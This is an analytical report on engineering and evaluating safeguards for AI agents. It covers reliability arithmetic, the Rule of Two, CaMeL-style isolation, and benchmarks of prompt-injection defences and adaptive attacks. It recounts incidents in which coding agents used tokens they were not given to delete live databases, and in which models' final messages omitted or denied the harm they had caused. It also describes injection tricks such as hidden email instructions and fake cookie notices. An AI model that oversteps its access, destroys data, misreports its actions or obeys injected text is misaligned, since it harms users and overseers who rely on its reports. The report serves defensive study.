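A reviewer can repair a run as well as stop it. Suppose a nurse checks the agent's work after step five and repairs 80% of the runs that have gone wrong.

1. After five steps, 0.95^5 ≈ 0.774 of the runs are correct and 0.226 have failed.
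2. The nurse repairs 0.8 × 0.226 ≈ 0.181, which brings the correct share to 0.955.
3. Five more steps reduce it to 0.955 × 0.774 ≈ 0.74.

A second review after step ten that repairs 80% of the new failures raises success to 0.955 × 0.955 ≈ 0.91. This assumes that the later review also misses any error the nurse missed at step five. If it instead repairs 80% of all remaining failures, old and new, success rises to 0.95.

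If a single review at the end repairs 80% of all failures, the success rate is 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.40 ≈ 0.92, far better than with a single review at the midpoint. It also takes less time than two reviews. At three minutes per review, reviewing 1,000 runs twice takes 100 hours and rescues about 313 runs, or 19 minutes of a nurse's time per rescued run. A single final review takes 50 hours and rescues about 321, or 9 minutes per rescued run.

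A final review comes too late if the agent has already sent the wrong form, so the company should put a review just before the first action that nobody can undo. Earlier reviews are also worthwhile if errors become harder to find or fix as the run continues.

Debnath suggests having people review only runs that meet certain conditions, such as high cost, low confidence or contact with a sensitive system. This saves time but can miss failures where the agent is confident and wrong. If only 60% of the failed runs meet the conditions, a final review repairs 48% of all failures instead of 80%, and success falls from 0.92 to 0.79.

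### When steps are not independent

These figures change if errors cluster. Suppose the agent gets 99% of steps right on the nine patient files in ten that are clean, but only 59% on the tenth, which is a poor scan. The average is still 95% per step, but the agent completes about 81% of ten-step runs instead of 60%, because most of the errors fall in the same few files. A step limit would help little here. The company should send poor scans to a person before the agent starts.

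Reviews can have the same problem. A model that checks the agent's work may misread the same scans as the agent, so it will catch fewer errors than a test with randomly chosen mistakes would suggest.

Agents also correct themselves. If an agent notices and repairs half of its errors, its effective success rate per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and a ten-step run succeeds 78% of the time. But performance often degrades as a run gets longer, so a success rate measured on the first few steps may overstate the rate at the fortieth.

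The formula therefore gives only a first guess. The company can then run the agent on old files that need 5, 10 and 20 steps, and set the limit where too few runs succeed from start to finish.

### One agent or several

Dividing the work among several agents adds handovers, which can also fail. Three agents sharing the ten steps need two handovers. If each step and handover succeeds 95% of the time, the run succeeds with probability 0.95^12 ≈ 0.54, compared with 0.60 for a single agent. An orchestrator, which Kim and colleagues describe as a "validation bottleneck", can make up the difference by checking what the other agents send back. It would have to repair about 13% of the failed runs to match a single agent, and the company would also pay for the orchestrator's tokens.

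The company should therefore start with one agent, and add others only if the work divides easily or the single agent stays below the 45% threshold that Kim and colleagues found. It may also divide the work for security, so that no single agent has all the access an attacker would need.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a simple limit on that access. In any one session, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these three properties:

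- It processes input that an outsider could have written.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An attacker needs all three to steal data. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message with hidden instructions to forward the user's inbox. The attack fails if the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders, works in a test environment without real data, or can't send anything to a stranger until a person checks it.

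The insurance agent has all three properties, since it reads referral letters, opens patient records and submits requests. It can't do its job without the letters and the records, so the company has to restrict what the agent sends. The harness can block every address except the insurer's, and a nurse can confirm each submission. If each confirmation takes one minute, 1,000 submissions take about 17 hours of nurses' time, and any request the agent finishes at night waits until morning.

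An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session, as long as it can't switch back. The insurance agent could look up the latest policy on the insurer's website, then lose its outside connection before it opens a patient's record. An instruction on the website might still mislead the agent, but it couldn't send the record anywhere.

Simon Willison, a programmer whose warning about a "lethal trifecta" of similar properties helped inspire the rule, argues in *New prompt injection papers* that two of the properties can be enough to cause harm. For example, an agent that has no private data but reads public comments and can edit a website might follow instructions in a comment to delete pages. He is right, and the rule is better understood as a minimum. Meta warns that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes or misleading answers, and that people may confirm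 a warning without reading it. In the insurance case, a hidden line could still change the diagnosis in a form that goes to the right insurer.

### Separating planning from reading

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, lets an agent use all three properties but controls how they interact. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, it builds on Willison's own earlier proposal to use two models, only one of which reads outside text. In the insurance case it would work like this:

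1. A planning model sees the nurse's request but no outside documents. It writes the whole task as a short program: read the letter, extract the diagnosis, find the policy rule and send the form to the insurer.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from the letter, a quarantined model reads it. This model has no tools and returns only a value in a fixed format, such as a diagnosis code.
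4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. If the program combines values, the result inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, fixed rules check the tags and allow the call, refuse it or ask the user.

A hidden line in the letter can't add a step that emails the record to a stranger, because the planning model wrote the program before any model read the letter. In Willison's original proposal, though, a hidden line could replace the address in a legitimate email. CaMeL's tags deal with this weakness by marking the new address as coming from the letter, so the interpreter can refuse to use it.

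CaMeL checks its rules only while the program runs, so an agent may do an hour of work before a rule blocks the last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before it starts. If some path through the program leads to a submission without a nurse's approval, the checker reports that path and the planning model tries again. The check treats loops cautiously, so it also blocks some safe programs.

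Some attacks remain possible. A hidden line could make the quarantined model return the wrong diagnosis code. An attacker may also influence which branch of the program runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It shows that a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could lead such an agent to a malicious website. The agent's plan already included closing cookie notices, so the attacker did not need to add a step.

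The protection can also fail between agents. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, gave each of three agents its own CaMeL. One agent read a database of job applicants that contained a hidden instruction. The orchestrator included a summary of the data in its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted, so the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

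The proposed remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels, so that a planning model never receives text from outside. In tests on five models with 949 attacks each, an average of 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and none with the separate channels. A company that divides its work among agents for security therefore also has to protect the messages between them.

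### What the defences cost

CaMeL loses few tasks when an agent can plan its work in advance, but it can't handle work where the next step depends on what the agent finds. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 tasks of this kind. For example, a shopping site may ask the agent to log in with a code sent by email. AgentDojo, the benchmark researchers most often use to test such defences, has 97 tasks, and only 6 of them require this kind of replanning.

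The table compares CaMeL with three other defences. Progent checks each tool call against rules that a model writes and updates. Spotlighting marks outside text so the model treats it with caution. ProtectAI's detector is a small model that screens outside text for instructions. The AgentDyn results are for GPT-4o, an older model.

| Defence | Test | Tasks completed without and with it | Attacks that succeeded without and with it |
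|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 84% and 77% | None with it |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn | 53% and 0% | 38% and 0% |
| Progent | Part of AgentDojo | 45% and 27% | 26% and 4% |
| Progent | AgentDyn | 53% and 7% | 38% and 2% |
| Spotlighting | AgentDyn | 53% and 55% | 38% and 28% |
| ProtectAI's detector | AgentDyn | 53% and 0% | 38% and 1% |

The AgentDojo figures come from *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), which cites the CaMeL result and reports its own measurement of Progent on a small open model. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens, and Progent made about 15 times as many model calls.

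CaMeL blocks every attack on AgentDyn, but only because the agent finishes none of the tasks, which makes the defence worthless there. That result may overstate CaMeL's weakness. *AutoDojo* (2026), which tests several defences on the same tasks, leaves CaMeL out because it needs extensive rules for each set of tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the failures on AgentDyn to CaMeL's fixed plan, but better rules might have let the agent finish some tasks.

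More capable models seem to lose less performance under the restrictions. On a benchmark of industrial tasks for several agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. For agents that operate a screen, Foerster and colleagues preserved at most 57% of the leading models' performance.

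The insurance company's workflow, unlike a web-browsing agent's, follows a fixed sequence, so its results should be closer to CaMeL's good result than to its bad one.

### What Chrome adopted and what it dropped

Google's Chrome browser has an agent that can shop and fill in forms for the user. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (December 2025), Parker described the agent's safeguards and said that CaMeL partly inspired one of them, the User Alignment Critic.

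| | CaMeL | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The planning model never sees outside content | The planning model reads web pages |
| Timing | It writes the whole plan before the work starts | It chooses each action as it goes |
| Checking an action | Fixed rules | A separate model, the critic, along with some fixed rules |
| Controlling data | Tags on every value | Limits on which websites the agent may read or act on |
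| Asking the user | When a rule requires it | Before it opens banking or medical sites, uses a saved password, pays or sends a message |

Chrome kept the idea that a trusted model should not see text from outside. Its critic model receives only details of the proposed action, such as the website and the button, and vetoes any action that doesn't serve the user's goal. A web page therefore can't give the critic instructions directly.

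Chrome dropped the fixed plan, so it lost CaMeL's guarantee that outside text can't add a step. A malicious page can still cause the planning model to propose a harmful action, which the critic then has to detect. The critic is also a model, so it can make mistakes. Parker doesn't explain the choice, but CaMeL's results on open-ended tasks suggest why a browser couldn't use a fixed plan.

The limits on websites also started out weaker than the full design. Chrome's engineers planned two lists, one of sites the agent may only read and one of sites where it may also act. The first release used only the second list, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected users' tasks before tightening them.

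*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes the same main safeguards for business customers, so the critic was still in use nearly eight months after Parker's post. Whenever Google changes the system, it measures how often simulated attacks succeed, but neither post gives the rate. Outsiders therefore can't judge how much the critic adds.

Digital Watch's *Chrome Gemini vulnerability allowed camera and file access* reports a serious flaw in Chrome's AI panel that could expose a user's camera, microphone and files. Google fixed it in January 2026. The flaw was in the panel's permissions, not the critic, which illustrates that an attacker can bypass a safeguard.

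The other comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) attacked a Gemini model through Google's cloud service with the service's defences switched on. Their attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, within 25 tries at each. Chrome has other safeguards, so the success rate there could be quite different, but defences around a model evidently don't stop every attack.

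### How many clean runs are enough

Before launch, the company needs to know how often its restricted agent still fails. Researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That is useful if someone can pick out the best attempt. A patient gets only one attempt, so the insurance company should measure how often all k attempts at the same task succeed. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 99.999% chance of at least one success in five attempts, but only a 59% chance of five successes.

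Repeating each task also shows what kind of problem the company has. If an agent always succeeds on nine files and always fails on the tenth, its average success rate is 90%, and all five attempts succeed on 90% of the files. The company can then find out what is wrong with the tenth file. If the agent instead has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the file, its average is still about 90%, but all five attempts succeed on only about 59% of the files, and the company needs a review for every file.

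For rare failures, the company can ask how many runs without a failure it would need to see. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − q)^n. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below q, the company needs this chance to be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3 / q

For a failure rate below 1%, this gives 299 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the requirement rises to about 470 runs. For a rate below 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. If a nurse takes five minutes to check each result, checking 300 runs takes 25 hours and checking 3,000 takes 250 hours.

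Even a 0.1% failure rate can be too high, since at 10,000 runs a day it means ten failures daily. An agent with a 0.5% failure rate would fail 50 times a day at that volume, yet it would still have a 22% chance of passing a 300-run test.

The calculation assumes that the test runs are independent and resemble real work. Running the same 20 files 15 times gives 300 results, but provides little evidence of how the agent would handle a kind of letter that isn't among the 20.

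### Attackers who adapt

Counting clean runs doesn't work for attacks, because an attacker looks for the case that the test left out. Peters-Gill and colleagues calculate that if none of 949 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4%, and even that limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the same test without any defence, but the researchers warn against concluding that it would resist stronger ones.

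In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) repeatedly attacked 12 published defences, scoring each attempt and using the result to improve the next. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most had originally let almost no attacks through. Spotlighting, one of the defences, let through as few as 1% of the standard attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones.

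Attackers can now leave this work to agents. Kurakin and colleagues had 16 agents work together, sharing notes and up to 320 tries per scenario. A scenario counted as resisted only if every try failed. With the external defences off, Google's most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the attack in 87% of scenarios over the first 150 tries and in 66% over all 320. It had resisted attacks by three weaker Gemini models in every scenario over 150 tries. A company that tests its defence with last year's attacker may therefore get a perfect score and still be vulnerable to a stronger one.

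The success rate of an attack also depends on the number of tries. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic in which attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each try had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten tries and 99% with a hundred, so some cases are evidently much harder to attack than others. But a company that quotes only the 4.7% understates the risk from an attacker who can try a hundred times.

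Defences outside the model have worked better so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but an ordinary software filter that checked each answer before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Progent also resisted an attack by Narisetty and colleagues, whose disguised request succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They tested one handmade attack on a weak model and work for a company that builds this type of defence, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

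The company can test such a restriction without waiting for an attack to fool the model. Its engineers can replace the model with a script that tries to send a record to a stranger, open another patient's file and submit a form without approval. The harness should block every attempt. The engineers should repeat the test with the sandbox or the rule checker switched off, to check that the agent stops rather than continuing without protection.

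### Why people stop reading approval requests

Human approval is harder to test because a person's attention changes. Suppose a nurse confirms 50 submissions a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. The nurse will see a harmful one about every 20 working days. Reading the other 999 carefully takes time and changes nothing, so the nurse gradually comes to assume that clicking "yes" is safe.

The evidence from Salerno and colleagues fits this explanation. A third of the practitioners they surveyed admitted to becoming less careful, and in the experiment they cite, people approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's task. Expertise doesn't guarantee protection either. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

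Fatigue can remove most of the benefit of a review. With two reviews that each repaired 80% of new failures, the ten-step agent succeeded 91% of the time. If tired nurses repair only 20%, success falls to 67%, not much better than the 60% without any review, and the company still pays for the nurses' 100 hours.

Fixed rules can approve routine actions, such as reading a policy, so that nurses review only the few unusual ones. To check whether the nurses are still reading the requests, the company can occasionally add a harmless fake one with an obvious fault, such as the wrong patient's name. If the nurses catch 12 out of 20 fakes, the company should use a catch rate of about 60% in its calculations instead of the 80% it hoped for.

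### Releasing the agent in stages

Tests before launch can't include every kind of letter, so the company should give the agent more freedom gradually. Debnath describes four stages: the agent observes how people do the work (shadow mode), assists them, acts alone within limits, and finally works without supervision.

In shadow mode, the insurance company could have the agent prepare each request without sending it, and compare it with the nurse's request. This takes computing and time to compare the results, but no patient depends on the agent yet. The next stages put patients at risk, so the number of cases matters. A company with 10,000 runs a day could give the agent 1% of them. The agent would complete 3,000 runs in 30 days, enough to show a failure rate below 0.1% if none of them fail. If the true rate is 0.1%, the company should expect three failures, compared with 300 if it had released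 the agent to everyone, but it would wait a month for most of the savings.

The company should decide in advance which failures will send the agent back a stage, because a tool is harder to withdraw once people rely on it. It should also move the agent back a stage after changing the model or adding a tool, since the earlier clean runs came from a different system.

Some agents should never reach the last stage. Debnath recommends full autonomy only for repetitive work that is easy to undo and for which the agent has all the information it needs. Preparing an insurance request may meet those conditions, but sending it doesn't, because the company can't take back a patient's record after sending it.

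## How much of the research reaches practice, and where it stops

A company can come up with most of these restrictions without reading any research. An engineer whose agent once emailed the wrong customer will add an approval step, and so will one who has read a paper about misdirected emails. The two approval steps look the same, so finding one in a product doesn't show that it came from research.

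### Four tests for adoption

Four tests help to separate influence from coincidence:

1. The company names the finding as a reason for the change.
2. The change came after the finding.
3. The change acts on the cause that the finding identified.
4. Someone measured the failure before and after the change, and it became rarer.

A case that passes the first three is good evidence that a finding changed a product. Only the fourth shows that the change helped.

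| Case | Named source | Came later | Acts on the same cause | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's critic model | CaMeL, as a partial inspiration | Yes | Partly, because Chrome dropped the fixed plan | Google measures it but hasn't published the rate |
| GitLab's sandbox for flows | Anthropic's open-source runtime | Yes | Yes | None published |
| IBM's diagnosis of IT agents | MAST | Yes | IBM proposed repairs but did not test them | None |
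| Anthropic's internet cut-off in its tests | Its own incidents | Yes | Yes | New measures blocked the known cases |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own alignment tests | Yes | Yes | None published |
| Step limits in the production survey | None | Unknown | Yes, for errors that build up | None |

Chrome is the clearest case of a product changing because of another team's published research, although that team, Google DeepMind, belongs to the same company. GitLab adopted a piece of software, which is easier than turning a finding into a design. Anthropic and OpenAI acted on failures they had found in their own models.

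The tests can miss real influence, because an engineer may pick up an idea from a conference talk or a default setting without ever learning which paper it came from. They can also overstate it, because citing research makes a product look well designed, which is why the third test matters.

### What the makers of agents disclose

Outsiders can apply the fourth test only if someone publishes results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what companies disclose about 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that people can use without programming skills. They filled in 45 fields for each agent using information public by 31 December 2025, then asked the companies for corrections. The companies sent substantive comments on only four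 agents.

| What the index found | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No information on testing by outsiders | 23 |
| Scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Documented sandboxing or similar isolation | 9 |
| A system card about the agent itself | 4 |

A system card is a developer's published report on a system's tests, risks and safeguards. Many developers publish one only for the underlying model. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* criticises this practice. Such a card leaves out the harness, the software around the model, which can change an agent's behaviour considerably. Even among the 13 most autonomous agents, only four have published safety tests of the agent itself, according to the study's website, AI Agent Index.

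Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. Across 30 agents, that makes 240 entries, and 135 were empty. Agents for businesses had the highest share of empty entries (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat agents (44%). Companies that buy agents to deploy therefore tend to get the least safety information.

A company may have run a test even if the field for it in the index is empty. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm look for security weaknesses in its Breeze agents but didn't publish the method or the results. The index also leaves out specialised agents, like the one that prepares insurance requests, and agents that companies use only internally.

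### Agents that companies withdrew

A survey of 2,527 senior managers at companies with at least 1,000 employees gives a rough idea of how often safeguards fall short. Sinch, which sells messaging and voice services to businesses, commissioned it. According to Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), 74% of companies with a live AI customer service agent had shut one down or rolled it back because of what the survey calls a governance failure. Among companies that described their safeguards as fully mature, the figure was 81%.

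The most common reason for withdrawing an agent was exposure of personal data (31%), followed by false statements or risk to the brand (21%) and the lack of an audit trail (17%). Without an audit trail, a company may withdraw an agent that has made no mistake, because nobody can check what it did. A withdrawal can also be a planned safeguard, since a company that releases an agent in stages should expect to move it back to an earlier stage sometimes.

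Sinch attributes the 81% to better monitoring, which helps companies notice failures that others miss. This is plausible, but some companies probably improved their safeguards because they had to withdraw an agent, and others may run more agents. If each agent independently has a 20% chance of being withdrawn, a company with six agents has a 74% chance of withdrawing at least one, and a company with eight has an 83% chance. The gap between 74% and 81% could therefore arise even if monitoring made no difference. To tell these explanations apart, a survey would need to count withdrawals per agent and ask when each company installed its safeguards.

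Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026) says that an independent panel supplied the respondents and that Sinch did not direct the findings. But Sinch benefits from a high figure. In ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*, its product chief argues that engineers spend too much time on safety systems that their communications infrastructure should provide, and Sinch sells that kind of infrastructure.

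Jitterbit (2026), which sells automation software, has more reason to report success. In its survey of 1,501 IT decision-makers, 2.5% of organisations reported a failed project or a negative return. Both results can be true, because a company might withdraw an agent for a week, repair it and still profit. Neither survey measures how often an agent fails at its tasks.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

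A single well-documented incident can show where everyone missed a known failure. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 the company's coding agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live production database that its customers depend on. Some rental companies could not find the records of people who had arrived to collect their cars.

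The deletion happened in four steps:

1. During a routine task, the agent ran into a problem with its login details.
2. It looked for a token, a string of characters that authorises requests, and found one in an unrelated file. In a post quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the company had created this token only to add and remove web domains.
3. The token in fact gave access to everything in the account at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent used it to delete a storage volume.
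4. Railway carried out the request immediately. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but programs that sent the same command directly did not.

The deletion also made the backups look unavailable. Railway later recovered all the data, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

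Anthropic already knew that the model might do something like this. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, published about 11 weeks earlier, describes a trial in which an employee asked the model to submit a code change. The model had no login for the task, so it found and used another user's token, although it was aware whose token it was. Anthropic wrote that better instructions could reduce such behaviour in coding work, and it changed Claude Code accordingly. The change did not protect PocketOS, which used Cursor, another company's harness.

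The finding was public, but it appeared about 90 pages into a document of more than 200. It is not known whether anyone at Cursor or PocketOS read it. Even a careful reader might have felt reassured, because the same document describes Opus 4.6 as less likely than earlier models to take directly destructive actions.

PocketOS and Railway could have prevented the deletion without knowing about this tendency. PocketOS could have kept the token where the agent couldn't find it, and The Daily WTF criticises the company for storing it in its code. Railway could have made clear how much access the token gave, and Abdelwahab concedes that its setup process did not. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project, but one for the production project might still have let the agent delete the database. The clearest omission was in testing, where an engineer could have tried the token on an unimportant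 volume and seen that it was deleted without a warning.

PocketOS had a written rule against destructive git commands (commands to the software that tracks code changes) unless the user asked for them, according to the agent's admission quoted in Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026). The rule didn't mention databases. In The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, Crane rightly concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing."

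The agent's confession, which news reports emphasized, is weak evidence of what went wrong. If a model often leaves out its mistakes, readers can't rely on its explanations of the ones it mentions. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents as offline tests. In 77 of the 136 runs in which Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, its final message omitted or denied the harm.

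Within a week of an AI agent deleting a customer's production database, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (1 May 2026) that customers would have 48 hours to undo deletions made by programs. It cited the incident as the reason, and had already built the same safeguard for deletions made on its website. The change passes the first three tests for adoption, but a customer's bad experience prompted it, not a paper. An agent whose token grants too much access can still cause an outage, although the customer can now undo the deletion.

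Other companies did not get this protection. In July 2026 a developer lost a live database when Claude Opus 5 mistook it for a test copy, and backups restored only part of the data, as Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. A year earlier, a coding agent from the software company Replit had deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes.

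### Where findings stop

Researchers study such deletions less than they study attacks. Wang and colleagues found that 88 of the 89 attacks researchers had demonstrated on released products involved an adversary, while 62 of the 72 incidents that caused harm outside research did not involve one. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events, including 92 failures without an attacker, and compares them with Zhan and colleagues' benchmark of 1,054 test cases, all of which contain a hidden instruction. A company that tested its agent only on that benchmark could get a perfect score without finding out that the agent runs its tests on the live database.

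Public reports probably exaggerate how much accidents outnumber attacks. A thief who steals data through an agent has no reason to announce it, whereas a company that loses its database can hardly hide the loss from customers. Research on attacks may also have helped reduce their number. When Wang and colleagues replayed 12 known prompt injection attacks on five models, the models did harm in only 2 of 180 runs.

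One well-documented obstacle is that production data is private. None of the 487 records Kumar and colleagues collected shows which tools the agent was allowed to use, and 390 don't show whether a safeguard held. A deployer would need both facts to learn from someone else's failure. Of the 51 rebuilt tests in which the five models initially did no harm, 11 needed a product detail that the public report had left out.

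The evidence that lessons stay inside one company is weaker. Anthropic's change to Claude Code is a good example, but one example doesn't show how common the problem is. Railway may also have missed an earlier warning. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo told the company that its built-in agent had deleted a database's disk while investigating a connection error, but it is unclear whether this happened before the PocketOS deletion.

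Experiments provide the best evidence that companies have safeguards that don't work. Wang and colleagues took the cases where each model failed most often, with harm in 85% to 98% of runs, and changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Runs that still ended in harm |
|---|---|
| Repeat the rule in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| Provide a safe method without mentioning it in the task | 67% to 100% |
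| Name the safe method in the task | 17% to 60% |
| After each tool result, warn of the hazard and its consequence | 2.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |

A deployer who has written a rule or built a safe test database may be much less protected than it seems. A warning about the hazard nearly eliminated the harm for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but someone has to know about the hazard before they can write the warning. Removing pressure from the task helped the two GPT models most, and cut harm to 16% of runs for GPT-5.6-sol.

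Release pressure is the most popular explanation and the one with the least evidence. Crane wrote that the industry connects agents to live systems faster than it builds ways to make them safe. That may be true, but Crane's company had left a powerful token in its files and had good reason to spread the blame. ITPro reports that 98% of Sinch's respondents were increasing their investment in AI, but this doesn't show that any of them skipped a test. Stronger evidence would be an internal record of a company launching an agent before finishing its planned tests. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that companies can sometimes resist the pressure to release.

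### From incidents back to experiments

Companies' failures can also inform research. The PocketOS deletion is now number 1469 in the public AI Incident Database (*Railway API*). *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) started from 3,754 records in that database and a similar one. Searching for agents and checking each candidate against the original news reports left 695 incidents, which the paper used to classify how interactions between people and agents fail.

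These databases can't show how often agents fail, because nobody records successful runs. They can also mislead readers about causes. In the catalogue by Kumar and colleagues, 8% of events involving simple assistants caused real harm, compared with 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents, but this difference doesn't by itself show that autonomy makes agents more dangerous.

But many of the events with assistants were researchers' demonstrations, which rarely hurt anyone. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted their full catalogue for this, the shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, from the lowest level of autonomy to the highest. Some of these figures rest on only one or two records of a given type, so they don't prove that autonomy is harmless either. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which could have influenced what they collected.

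Wang and colleagues get more out of a report by turning it into an experiment. They build two copies of the situation that differ only in the hazard blamed for the harm, run the same model in both, and calculate

effect = P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it)

In one copy of the Replit incident, the software tests used the live database, and models wiped the live records in about half of the runs. In the other copy, the tests used a temporary database, and models wiped the live records in none of the 15 runs. Across all 108 rebuilt tests, the five models did harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it.

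The researchers report reproducing the harm in 89% of the tests, but that figure overstates how many of the incidents would still happen. The five models did harm in only 57 of the 108 tests (53%). The other 39 reproductions came from older or weaker models, or from tests the researchers had adjusted, for example by giving the agent more time.

The reconstructions also involve guesswork. AI agents built them, and when a different model rebuilt 11 of the incidents from the same records, only six of the new versions matched the originals on whether the incident recurred.

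The method is still promising because it is cheap and doesn't require private data. Building a test cost $3.28 on average, and running the whole collection on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47. The insurance company could not publish a trace full of patient records, but it could publish a rebuilt version with invented patients. To be useful, that version would need to include details that incident reports usually omit, such as the model's version, the system prompt, the harness and the tool result just before the harmful action.

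The new state laws don't require companies that only deploy agents to describe their failures, and doing so mostly helps their competitors.

### Lost knowledge or sound engineering

Companies that deploy agents sometimes seem not to use what is already known about preventing failures. Agents deleted live databases in July 2025, April 2026 and July 2026. The first case was widely reported, and the basic remedy, giving a program no more access than it needs, is much older than AI agents. Even so, each company seems to have learned to limit access only after its own loss.

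But teams can also have good engineering reasons to ignore research. Most of the teams in the production survey ran their agents through fixed workflows, so experiments on agents that sabotage one another were of little use to them. Some defences also reduce an agent's usefulness by more than the added safety justifies. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, asking a simulated user to confirm actions prevented all harm, but GPT-5.6-luna then finished only 7 of 27 tasks (26%), compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without a defence. Other proposals have little supporting evidence. Syed and colleagues class some safeguards as largely conceptual and acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their own six-phase framework for developing agents.

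The right interpretation depends on whether the company's existing constraints already block the cause of the failure. If the insurance agent can send messages only to the insurer, its deployer can safely skip most papers on new ways to trick an agent into emailing a stranger. But if there is a powerful access token on the agent's machine, the deployer can't skip the finding that models search for other people's tokens. PocketOS could have ignored that finding if it had kept its tokens out of the agent's reach.
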